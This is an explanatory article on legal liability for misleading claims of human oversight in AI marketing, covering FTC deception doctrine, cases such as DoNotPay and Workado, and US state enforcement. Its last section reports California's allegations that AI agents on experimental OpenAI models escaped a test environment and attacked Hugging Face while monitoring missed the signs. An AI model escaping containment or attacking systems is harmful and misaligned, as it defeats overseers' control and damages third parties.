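# Legal liability for misleading claims of human oversight in AI marketing

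## What companies claim about human oversight, and how the claims can mislead

A human oversight claim is a statement to buyers, users, investors or the public that people supervise, review or can correct what an AI system does. Companies that sell AI for medicine, recruitment, law and accounting make such claims on their product pages, in phrases like "human in the loop" and "expert verified". If a claim misleads people who rely on it, the company may be liable to them or to a regulator. Most of the law involved is older than modern AI and covers deceptive advertising, securities fraud and breach of contract. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems.

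Companies make these claims because buyers seem to value human oversight. Salesforce, which sells business software, cites a survey in which 63% of workers worldwide said that human oversight would build their trust in AI. Hello Heart's *The Humans Behind the AI* (2026) urges employers who are choosing a health benefit to treat clinical oversight as a buying criterion. Both companies sell oversight, so neither is a neutral source. But a seller who presents a feature as a reason to buy will find it hard to argue later that the feature was immaterial, meaning unlikely to matter to the buyer's decision.

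### What the terms mean

In its strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Their causal test is whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. A bank's program that cannot send a loan refusal until an officer approves it has a human in the loop. If the program sends the refusal unless the officer stops it within the hour, the officer is on the loop. Someone who reviews the week's refusals every Friday is also on the loop in this scheme, but can only change how the program treats later applicants.

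The phrase "human in the loop" is used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback that trained the model. A worker who labels training data and never sees a customer's case is therefore "in the loop" in the machine learning sense, but a patient or job applicant probably wouldn't take the phrase to mean that.

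Even the strict sense does not guarantee oversight. A person who approves every output as a matter of routine is still a gate but provides no oversight, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Overloaded reviewers and fluent output tend to make substantive review ceremonial. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A company could therefore advertise a human in the loop without saying anything literally false, even if that person approves every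 output without questioning it.

AI washing means overstating what a company's AI is or does. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested its effect on 28 students, who did the same pointing task three times with an ordinary office mouse. For two of the rounds, the researchers pretended that AI was assisting the mouse. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of the mouse did not differ significantly. A label can thus raise expectations while the product stays the same. The experiment tested only the label "AI", so applying the result to "overseen by experts" is a guess by analogy.

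Humanwashing means using the mention of human involvement to make an AI system look safer than it is known to be. (Some scholars of business ethics had earlier used the word for robots that look misleadingly human, which is a different matter.)

### Six phrases and five questions

Six companies' websites show the range of current wording. This language is common in the industry, and none of it is evidence that a company has deceived anyone.

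- Health: Pager Health's *Governed by design, trusted by clinicians*, about software that guides health-plan members to care, has the line "A clinician makes the call, every time."
- Health: Hello Heart writes that a clinical team "regularly reviews" the outputs of its chatbot, Nia.
- Hiring: Trindel, in *AI in Hiring*, writes for the software company Workday that "Humans remain in the loop and in control".
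- Law: Superlegal's *AI Law Firm for Builders*, about a contract-review service, offers "expert oversight on every agreement".
- Finance: Intuit launched AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, in its QuickBooks accounting software in July 2025 with the assurance that "the customer is always in control".
- Agents: StackAI, whose customers build their own agents, sells a human-in-the-loop feature that lets them automate risky work with "complete peace of mind".

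A buyer who wanted to know what people do in each of these products would have to ask five things:

1. Who reviews the output?
2. What share of outputs do they review?
3. Does the review come before or after the output takes effect?
4. What power does the reviewer have to change it?
5. With what result: how often does the review find or correct an error?

No phrase among the six answers all five, and some answer hardly any.

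Companies mean different people when they advertise human oversight. Pager Health means a licensed clinician, and Superlegal means attorneys. Workday, Intuit and StackAI mean the customer's own people (recruiters, business owners and compliance staff). These three vendors are describing the conduct of people they do not employ and may never observe. Mitchell and colleagues find this pattern across the industry, with vendors telling users to audit and double-check while the tools users would need are "virtually absent".

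The share of outputs that humans review depends on what one counts. Superlegal says that legal professionals validate every edit and that attorneys review and approve every contract. A lawyer who checks only the software's edits may miss a bad clause that the software left unchanged, whereas a lawyer who reads the whole contract might notice it. Zeni, which combines AI accounting with human experts, writes that its experts review what the AI flags and sign off the monthly close. Whether they would catch an error that the AI did not flag depends on what the sign-off involves. Pager Health says the clinician decides "every time", but the AI runs the conversation, and fixed protocols determine whether a case needs a clinician. "Every time" therefore covers every clinical decision, and such decisions may arise in a small or large share of conversations.

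On timing, Hello Heart writes that its team reviews outputs and then updates the chatbot's guardrails. The most natural reading is that this review happens after the member has seen the answer, so it can improve only later answers. Companies are most emphatic about the reviewer's power, but they give the least information about it. Trindel writes that hiring teams decide whether and how to use the AI's recommendations, and there is no reason to doubt that they have this authority. But *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment, which it says requires expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review six hundred applications has the authority but not the time to judge each one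 independently.

None of the six phrases describes the results of human review. The companies may well have records of how many contracts the attorneys changed, or how often a clinician departed from the AI's suggestion, but a reader cannot infer these figures from the slogan.

### The case against the loop, and a reply

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the metaphor in "human in the loop" is the problem. In early engineering work on remotely supervised machines, there was a real loop in which sensors sent information one way, instructions went back the other way, and a human could be part of the circuit. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means receiving information, normally without needing to act on it. A system that scores loan applicants or ranks candidates has no engineering loop, because information comes in from many sources, a decision goes out,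 and nothing routinely returns. Describing such a system as "human in the loop" therefore offers the reassurance of a control loop when the person may only be receiving information. The phrase also hides important details, such as what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

They add that a human's presence does not by itself improve decisions, citing a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect the human has, and what evidence shows it. They conclude that the phrase is probably humanwashing when a human in a decision process has no evident effect.

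Wilson and colleagues explain persuasively what is wrong with the loop metaphor, and Baum and Laux agree, but the conclusion Wilson and colleagues draw goes somewhat too far. Baum and Laux show that one can keep the loop vocabulary and define it exactly. They also point out that a watchful supervisor who never intervenes still serves a purpose, because they would have stopped a defective output. A reviewer may have "no evident effect" because they never read anything, or because they review carefully and the system seldom errs. Wilson and colleagues also do not measure how buyers understand the phrase, and argue instead from the history of the language.

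A fairer objection is that advertising is short, and a short phrase can be accurate if the details support it. In *Accurx's Approach to Building AI Products*, Davies applies the stock phrase "human-in-the-loop" to Accurx, a British supplier of software to clinicians, and explains that a healthcare professional reviews and confirms AI outputs before they inform patient care. Separately, Accurx's own clinicians write the safety criteria for each feature, evaluate test outputs against them and sign the feature off. Included Health, an American healthcare company, reports that during a 2025 pilot of its AI assistant, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist manually reviewed all of the assistant's clinical interactions every day for seven weeks. This account identifies who reviewed the interactions and what share they reviewed, and is mostly clear about the timing.

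A claim of human oversight that was true at launch can become false if the company later reduces the oversight but leaves the claim unchanged. Oversight often shrinks as a product matures, and for legitimate reasons. Airtable, which sells tools for building workflows with AI agents, advises customers to start with more human oversight than they think they need and reduce it as the agents prove reliable.

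### Two directions of deception

Overstating human supervision is the more obvious way to mislead. Buyers believe that a person checks the machine when the check is missing, meaningless or much less thorough than the company implies. A company can also do the opposite and present a service as automatic while people do much of the work out of sight. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found this in its 2025 order against Presto, which sold voice-ordering technology for drive-through restaurants. Hiding human labour is a form of AI washing, and it usually exaggerates what the technology can do rather than the safeguards, as humanwashing does.

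Overstating human supervision and overstating automation both misrepresent the human's role in producing the result, which buyers rely on when making practical judgments. Buyers who believe people supervise the work are less alert to errors, while those who believe it is automated may change their expectations about what the service will cost, how fast it can grow and who will see their data. Zeni displays a sample month's accounts with 86% of the work attributed to AI and 14% to its experts, and a figure like that could mislead if it were wrong in either direction. Its competitor Pilot describes its own bookkeeping automation as "always human-reviewed for accuracy" and Zeni's as fully automated with some customer support. The two companies may be counting different tasks, but both evidently expect customers to care how much of the work people do.

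### An invented example

Suppose that a company sells hospitals a program that reads a patient's record and drafts a one-page summary for the next doctor. The company's website describes the program as "overseen by clinicians". The product is invented, but the phrase is typical, and at least four arrangements would fit it:

- A nurse employed by the company reads every summary before the hospital receives it, and can rewrite it.
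- A doctor employed by the company reads 2% of the summaries a week after delivery.
- A panel of clinicians approved the design before launch and has not met since.
- The hospital's own doctors must click "accept" before a summary enters the record.

If one draft omits a penicillin allergy, the nurse has a chance to catch the omission in time. The company's doctor will probably never see that summary, or will see it a week late, and the panel won't see it at all. The hospital's doctor is formally in the loop, but can find the omission only by opening the full record, which is the work the program was supposed to save. The company could also deceive the hospital by hiding human involvement. If it sold the program as fully automatic while contract staff wrote half of the summaries by hand, the hospital would be sending patients' records to strangers without knowing it.

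### Who can act on a misleading claim

The legal remedies depend largely on who received the claim. A shareholder who read about the summary program in an annual report has different remedies from a patient who read about it on a website. The hospital, as a business customer, would look first to its contract.

| Legal route | Who can bring a case | Whom the law protects | Must they show intent? |
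|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | The Federal Trade Commission | Consumers, including small businesses | No |
| State consumer protection law (US) | State attorneys general; in most states, consumers too | Mainly consumers in the state | Usually not |
| Securities law (US) | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | Investors | Investors who sue for fraud must show intent or recklessness; the Commission can bring some charges for negligence |
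| Contract and fraud law (US) | The customer | The customer | Not for breach of contract; for fraud, knowledge or recklessness |
| AI Act (EU) | National authorities | People whose health, safety or rights a system may affect | No, though intent can raise the fine |
| Consumer law (EU) | National authorities, consumer organisations, consumers | Consumers | No |
| Consumer law (UK) | The Competition and Markets Authority, local trading standards; in some cases consumers | Consumers | Not in civil cases |

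## The Federal Trade Commission: what a vague phrase means and what proof it needs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 does not mention AI or human oversight, so a case about a phrase like "overseen by clinicians" would depend on the general law of deceptive advertising. The FTC summarized much of that law in two short policy statements in the 1980s.

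The earlier document, the *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), is a letter to a congressional committee chairman that draws its rules from past cases. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that any customer was actually misled.

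The hypothetical program that summarises patients' records for hospitals is a useful test of these rules because its slogan, "overseen by clinicians", could describe four quite different arrangements.

### What the phrase claims

An express claim states its meaning directly. If the website said "a nurse checks every summary before delivery", the FTC and the company could dispute only whether a nurse does. "Overseen by clinicians" expressly claims only that some clinicians supervise the program in some way. Anything more that a hospital takes from the phrase is an implied claim. The FTC identifies implied claims from an advertisement's net impression, which is the overall message it gives a reasonable reader, regardless of its individual words.

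An old Listerine label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about bad breath, colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two lines side by side conveyed that Listerine could cure or prevent colds because it killed germs. An AI vendor's page layout can have the same effect. If "overseen by clinicians" appears next to a photograph of a nurse at a screen and a sentence about patient safety, the page implies that somebody with clinical training checks the summaries before they can do harm. The same phrase would imply much less in a paragraph about how the company designed its software.

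When an advertisement's implied meaning is unclear from the advertisement alone, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey or expert testimony. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed native Alaskans had made them by hand. The company's best defence is to argue that "oversee" is a vague verb, since a manager can oversee a warehouse without opening every box, so the FTC should have to prove that hospitals took the phrase to mean someone checked each summary.

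The defence has limits. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a phrase has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The agency also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it, so an internal email in which a marketing manager hopes customers will picture a nurse working on each summary would be strong evidence against the company. The company is not liable for outlandish readings, such as the belief, in the FTC's example, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

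### Whether it would mislead a reasonable buyer

The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its intended audience, taking into account what that audience knows. A hospital's purchasing team probably includes clinicians and IT staff who have seen vendors use "oversight" to mean many different things. The company would argue that such readers ask for details before they sign. This argument is reasonable for a sales brochure aimed at hospitals, but it would barely help the company if the same phrase appeared on a page for patients.

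The company might also call the phrase puffery, meaning praise too vague or obviously exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on. In its 1972 Pfizer decision, the FTC described puffery as the kind of claim for which no consumer would expect documentation. StackAI's "complete peace of mind" is probably puffery if it stands alone. "Overseen by clinicians" is harder to defend as puffery because it names a profession and an activity, and a buyer could reasonably expect records of both. An exaggerated claim may not count as puffery either. When the seller of a television antenna defended the words "electronic miracle" as puffery, the FTC answered that, among the seller's other inflated claims, they would lead consumers to believe the antenna was superior.

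How the slogan fares depends on the arrangement behind it:

- If the company's nurse reads and can correct every summary before delivery, the phrase is true on any sensible reading.
- If the company's doctor reads 2% of summaries a week late, the phrase is true of the program as a whole and false of almost every summary. The case would turn on which reading hospitals adopt.
- If a panel approved the design and never met again, even the modest reading fails, because "overseen" suggests something that is still going on.
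- If the hospital's own doctors click "accept", clinicians are certainly involved, but the hospital may have thought it was buying their supervision rather than supplying it.

The company in the second case has said nothing literally false, but it has left out the share and the timing. Section 5 covers omissions that turn a statement into a half-truth. Leaving out information that would help the buyer is deceptive only if it fails to correct a false belief that the advertisement or the sale itself created.

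A footnote often fails to correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and the FTC considers what they are likely to notice. Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, advertised a survey of independent service technicians and disclosed in fine print that it had included only "Litton authorized" agencies. The FTC held that the fine print did not correct the headline, though in the same case it accepted fine print for a qualification of minor relevance. If a banner suggests that clinicians check every summary, a small note reading "clinical oversight consists of periodic sampling" would probably fail because it contradicts the banner's main claim. Putting "Clinicians check a 2% sample each week" in the banner itself would avoid this problem.

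In the FTC's view, a company may break the law if it uses a deceptive claim to make first contact with a buyer, even if the buyer learns the facts before paying. A hospital contract that sets out the review procedure in full still helps the company, because the FTC considers the whole course of dealing and hospitals have lawyers who read contracts. Courts have also overruled the FTC when it went too far. In 1976 an appeals court rejected its position that no qualifying words could stop the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being deceptive.

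### Whether the point is material

A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if it is implied and the seller intended it, or if it significantly involves health or safety. "Overseen by clinicians" falls into the last category when it describes software that summarises medical records.

The company can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the hospital chose the program for its price and its fit with the existing record system, and that the hospital's doctors remained responsible for their own decisions. But the hospital's conduct after the purchase also counts, and a hospital that thinks a nurse has already checked the summary may let its doctors skip the full record.

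It would not help a company much to argue that human review adds little, so nobody lost anything by its absence. The review of studies that Wilson and colleagues cite in their paper on humanwashing lends the premise some support, but the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. If hospitals prefer a program whose output clinicians review, a false claim of such review is material even if the clinicians would have caught nothing. A higher price or a survey, perhaps one like Salesforce's, can be evidence of the preference.

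### False, or merely unsupported

The FTC can challenge a claim on two theories. Under the falsity theory, it must prove that the claim is untrue as a reasonable buyer would understand it, for example with staff rosters that list no nurse on weekends. Under the reasonable basis theory, it need only show that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

The second theory comes from the Pfizer case. Pfizer had advertised that a sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in sensitive skin, and the FTC declared that a company needs support for such a claim before making it. An early law review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, pointed out that an advertiser without prior support breaks the law even if the claim is true.

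Under the FTC's 1984 *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation*, anyone who makes an objective claim implies that they have good grounds for it. Consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the grounds were missing, so making it without them is itself deceptive. The duty to have grounds also covers implied claims, if consumers could reasonably read the ad that way. The FTC enforces this duty by asking the company for its evidence in a private letter or, if necessary, a compulsory demand. EU consumer law also lets authorities require a trader to produce evidence.

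An advertiser that claims a specific level of proof must have at least that level. The FTC's examples of such claims are "tests prove", "doctors recommend" and "studies show". "Overseen by clinicians" describes a process, so it is not quite a claim of this kind. "Clinically verified summaries" comes much closer, because it means that clinicians have established that the summaries are right. A company that used those words would need clinicians to have established this, probably for each summary if hospitals understood the plural that way.

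Where the advertisement states no level, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis from six factors, which Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, traces to the Pfizer case:

1. the type of claim
2. the type of product
3. the consequences if the claim is false
4. the benefits if it is true
5. the cost of developing the evidence
6. the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For the summary program, most of these favor requiring solid evidence. The claim concerns safety, and the hospital cannot check it because the clinicians work out of sight at another company. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, and the danger grows if the hospital's doctors read less carefully because they trust the vendor's clinicians. Cost matters less than usual. A drug company may need an expensive trial to support a claim, but a vendor can cheaply check what its own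 staff do from a log of who opened which summary and what they changed. Proving that the reviewers catch errors costs more, since somebody has to plant known errors in a sample and count how many are corrected, but it is still far cheaper than a clinical trial.

The factor that most favors the company is the benefit of a truthful claim. Hospitals benefit from being able to tell programs with real clinical review from those without it, and a very heavy burden of proof might lead honest vendors to say nothing. A company could reasonably argue that a modest claim, such as "clinicians review a sample of summaries", should need only records showing that they do. The sixth factor is the most uncertain. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary on a case about AI detection software, observed that standards of evidence for AI performance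 claims were still developing. Standards for claims about the people who check AI are unlikely to be more developed.

Evidence that the company gathers after publishing the claim has limited uses. Suppose it first tests the reviewers after the FTC's letter arrives, and they do very well. The FTC may decide not to sue or settle for a narrower order, and it may use the test to interpret evidence that the company already had. But the company still violated the law by publishing the claim without a basis for it.

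### How the FTC has applied the rules

In *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, the FTC challenged a company that charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, that its employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and that it had not employed or retained attorneys to do so. A user who wanted to sue for assault could enter only a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter. The FTC charged that the claim to operate like a human lawyer was either false or misleading, or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to choose between the two theories.

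The FTC treated checks by lawyers as evidence DoNotPay should have had to support its performance claim. It did not accuse the company of promising such checks and then not doing them. One advertisement told customers that "our professional team is available to answer your questions", which is close to a human oversight claim. The FTC quoted the line but brought no separate charge over it.

Under the final order of January 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also requires the company to have "competent and reliable evidence" before claiming that a service performs like a professional. The FTC defined this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, by methods their profession accepts. The order's list of professional services includes medical and bookkeeping services, so the requirement would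 also apply if DoNotPay began offering those.

In the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company had evidence, but it did not match the claim. Workado sold a tool for spotting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts. The 98% came from the students' tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best result was 74.5%.

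The FTC's press release gave a lower figure, which became the famous one, of 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, against the 98% that Workado advertised. According to the complaint, 53.2% was the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model correctly identified as AI-written. The difference between overall accuracy and the share of cases caught also matters for human review. If only one summary in a hundred contains a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything is "99% accurate" and catches none of the errors. A vendor that advertised this accuracy to suggest that its reviewers catch 99% of errors would be repeating Workado's mistake.

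Workado paid nothing, but it had to notify its subscribers, and it must have evidence for any claim about the tool's effectiveness each time it makes the claim. That rule would cause problems for a company that cuts its review team but doesn't update its website. The FTC also required Workado to keep its test data and its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected use. Two advocacy groups asked for compulsory third-party testing, and the agency declined. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the notice that invited public comment, included a further duty to publish a description of the evidence behind each claim. The final order refers to that duty in a definition but does not contain it.

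The nearest case on a broken promise of review concerns content moderation rather than an AI product. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) and the state of Utah acted against Aylo, which runs Pornhub and other pornography sites. Aylo had promised to review quickly any video that users flagged as showing child sexual abuse or as posted without consent. The agencies alleged that it did not look at such a video until it had received at least 16 flags. The FTC announced a $15 million penalty, suspended once Aylo paid $5 million to Utah. It also announced an order that requires Aylo to run a programme to keep such material off its sites and bars it from misrepresenting its efforts to do so. A threshold like Aylo's can make a promise of review false even when the company has a real review team. An AI vendor whose experts see only the outputs that its software flags also has a threshold, and a case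 could turn on what the vendor tells customers about it. The comparison is limited because the content was serious enough to attract enforcement whatever Aylo had promised.

Section 5 also covers companies that sell only to other businesses. In May 2026 the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and target advertisements at them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the agency alleged that the firms collected no voice data and instead resold email lists bought from data brokers. The deceived customers were small businesses. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, which the FTC said it would use for refunds. DLA Piper counted this as the thirteenth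 AI-washing case since 2024 and found that seven of the latest eight involved claims made to businesses. A hospital is larger and better advised than those customers, which affects how a reasonable buyer in its position would read an advertisement, but being a business would not by itself put it outside Section 5.

The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying the deceptive sales material that Cox Media Group used. The same theory could apply to the summary company if it supplied hospitals with a patient leaflet containing the phrase "overseen by clinicians", even though the hospitals would hand it out.

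None of these cases concerned a company that overstated human review of an AI product. Neither did any of the cases in Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025), a law firm's survey of the agency's AI cases up to October 2025. Most of the surveyed cases involved promises of easy income or claims about what the software could do. Any prediction of how the FTC would treat "overseen by clinicians" is therefore an inference from general doctrine and related cases. The four cases above ended in settlements or proposed settlements, so no court ruled on whether the FTC had read the advertisements correctly.

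The Growth Cave case is a closer precedent for hiding human work behind a claim of automation. The company sold software that it said would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). But the customers did this hidden work themselves, so they would have discovered it fairly soon. A company that secretly used contract staff could hide the work from its customers for much longer.

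### The agency's position in 2026

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 settlement order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The order had banned Rytr from offering a feature that generated product reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, its tool had legitimate uses, and nothing in the complaint showed that it knew of customers publishing fake reviews. The FTC also said the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

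The Rytr decision was about whether a toolmaker is responsible for its customers' lies. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities, and cited DoNotPay as an example. *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, interpreted the decision as a sign that the agency had largely stopped bringing cases about what AI products can do. The Cox Media Group action has since made that interpretation hard to sustain.

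Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had made the same distinction when he voted for the DoNotPay settlement. He wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that AI companies must meet the same standards of honesty as any other business, but that Congress has given the agency no power to regulate AI as such. On that view, the FTC cannot require the summary company to employ any clinicians, but it can act if the company falsely says that it does.

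On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI and took comments until the end of that month. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal departs from the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. It targets AI companies that, without adequate disclaimers, steer their systems' outputs towards aims that users do not expect. The proposal therefore concerns the purpose of the outputs rather than who checks them. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes the proposal as restating the familiar test of deception, so the 1983 framework still governs. Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* that Ferguson warned in September that responsibility for "rogue" AI lies with the people who operate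 it.

### Orders and money

The FTC is better placed to stop a claim than to recover what customers paid because of it. For decades it went straight to federal court for refunds, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision it had relied on does not authorise courts to award them. To recover money in a case that rests on Section 5 alone, DLA Piper explains, the agency must first obtain a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then bring a second action in court. There it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Inventing clinicians would probably meet that standard, but stretching the word "overseen" to cover a review of a weekly sample might not, even if the advertising was deceptive.

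Companies often agree to pay anyway, as DoNotPay did, because a settlement ends the case. The FTC's orders against DoNotPay and Workado last at least 20 years, and violating a final order can bring civil penalties. The maximum was $53,088 per violation when the FTC announced the Workado settlement. A company may therefore pay little under Section 5 for a first deceptive claim about human oversight, but repeating the claim after an order could be very expensive. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state attorneys general can enforce state consumer protection laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation.

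## State attorneys general and promises of review and monitoring

Every US state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and the state's attorney general can usually enforce it in court. Most of these laws resemble the FTC Act in what they prohibit. Florida's requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so a Florida court would probably judge "overseen by clinicians" by its net impression, as the FTC would. The states' powers to investigate and punish differ more from the FTC's.

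### What the states can do

Unlike the FTC, a state attorney general can usually seek civil penalties for a first deception. The maximum is $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law and $10,000 under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida also sought up to $10,000 per violation when it sued OpenAI in June 2026.

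These sums are small for a large technology company, but a court may find many violations. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court counted each misleading brochure or other communication as a violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total in 2022. If a court counted violations the same way, a vendor that gave 10,000 Californian patients a leaflet with a false claim of clinical oversight could in theory owe $25 million, at $2,500 per leaflet.

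Attorneys general can also issue subpoenas before they sue. California law lets its attorney general require an advertiser to produce the evidence behind a factual claim, much as the FTC can. Private plaintiffs lack this power, and a California appeals court held in 2003 that they bear the burden of proving an advertisement false. The difference matters for claims about human review because the company holds the staff rosters and review logs.

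Many states let customers sue, but the terms vary. In California, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can obtain an injunction and restitution but not damages. Texas allows damages but excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more. A large Texas hospital that bought the summary program therefore could not sue under the state's deception law, but the attorney general could still act over the claims that misled it.

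In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy organisations brought a private suit in California for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by arguing that the companies have been frank about the dangers of their technology and cannot control it. The suit is therefore a less direct test of deceptive claims than the one California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI four days later.

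### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI comes closer than any of the FTC's AI cases to challenging a promise of oversight. It followed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such testing took place "under strict control and with constant oversight".

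That phrase is the state's paraphrase, not a quotation from OpenAI. The introduction to the complaint summarises the company's assurances and sets alleged facts against them:

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later |
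| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies |
| The test environments were secure enough to contain the models | OpenAI went on testing despite evidence that they were not. It has since told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, describes the state's allegation that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. The framework sets out how OpenAI will handle dangerous capabilities in its models.

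These are all allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, so the dispute is likely to be about what the company promised, what it knew and whether its precautions were adequate. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general, who accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas.

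The point about other laboratories may help OpenAI against the charge that its testing was unreasonable, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception. A state could not accuse a rival of falsely promising constant oversight if the rival had never promised it, even if that rival lost control of its agents just as often.

OpenAI's exact words will matter if the case goes to trial. "Constant" is a factual claim that a company's records could confirm or disprove, so it would be hard to defend as puffery. If OpenAI wrote only that it monitors its models during testing, the state would have to show that readers took this to mean uninterrupted monitoring. It is also unclear whether people or AI systems were supposed to do the monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that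 many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A company with such a system could truthfully say that its oversight never stopped, even if no employee looked at the results for days, but many readers would probably assume that people were doing the monitoring.

The delay in discovering the attack is good evidence that the oversight failed, but only moderate evidence that it was absent, because people can monitor a system and still miss an attack. OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" earlier signs. If employees saw the signs and carried on, people were watching but did not use their power to intervene. If nobody saw them, the assurance of constant oversight looks more fundamentally false. Internal messages and alert logs could show which happened.

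California may also win without proving that any statement was misleading. According to Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, the state makes two kinds of claim. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state bases its fraud theory on both misleading statements about safety and the deceptive conduct of the agents themselves. It also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers interference with the rights of a whole community. Here the state relies on the harm and danger to people with computers connected to the internet.

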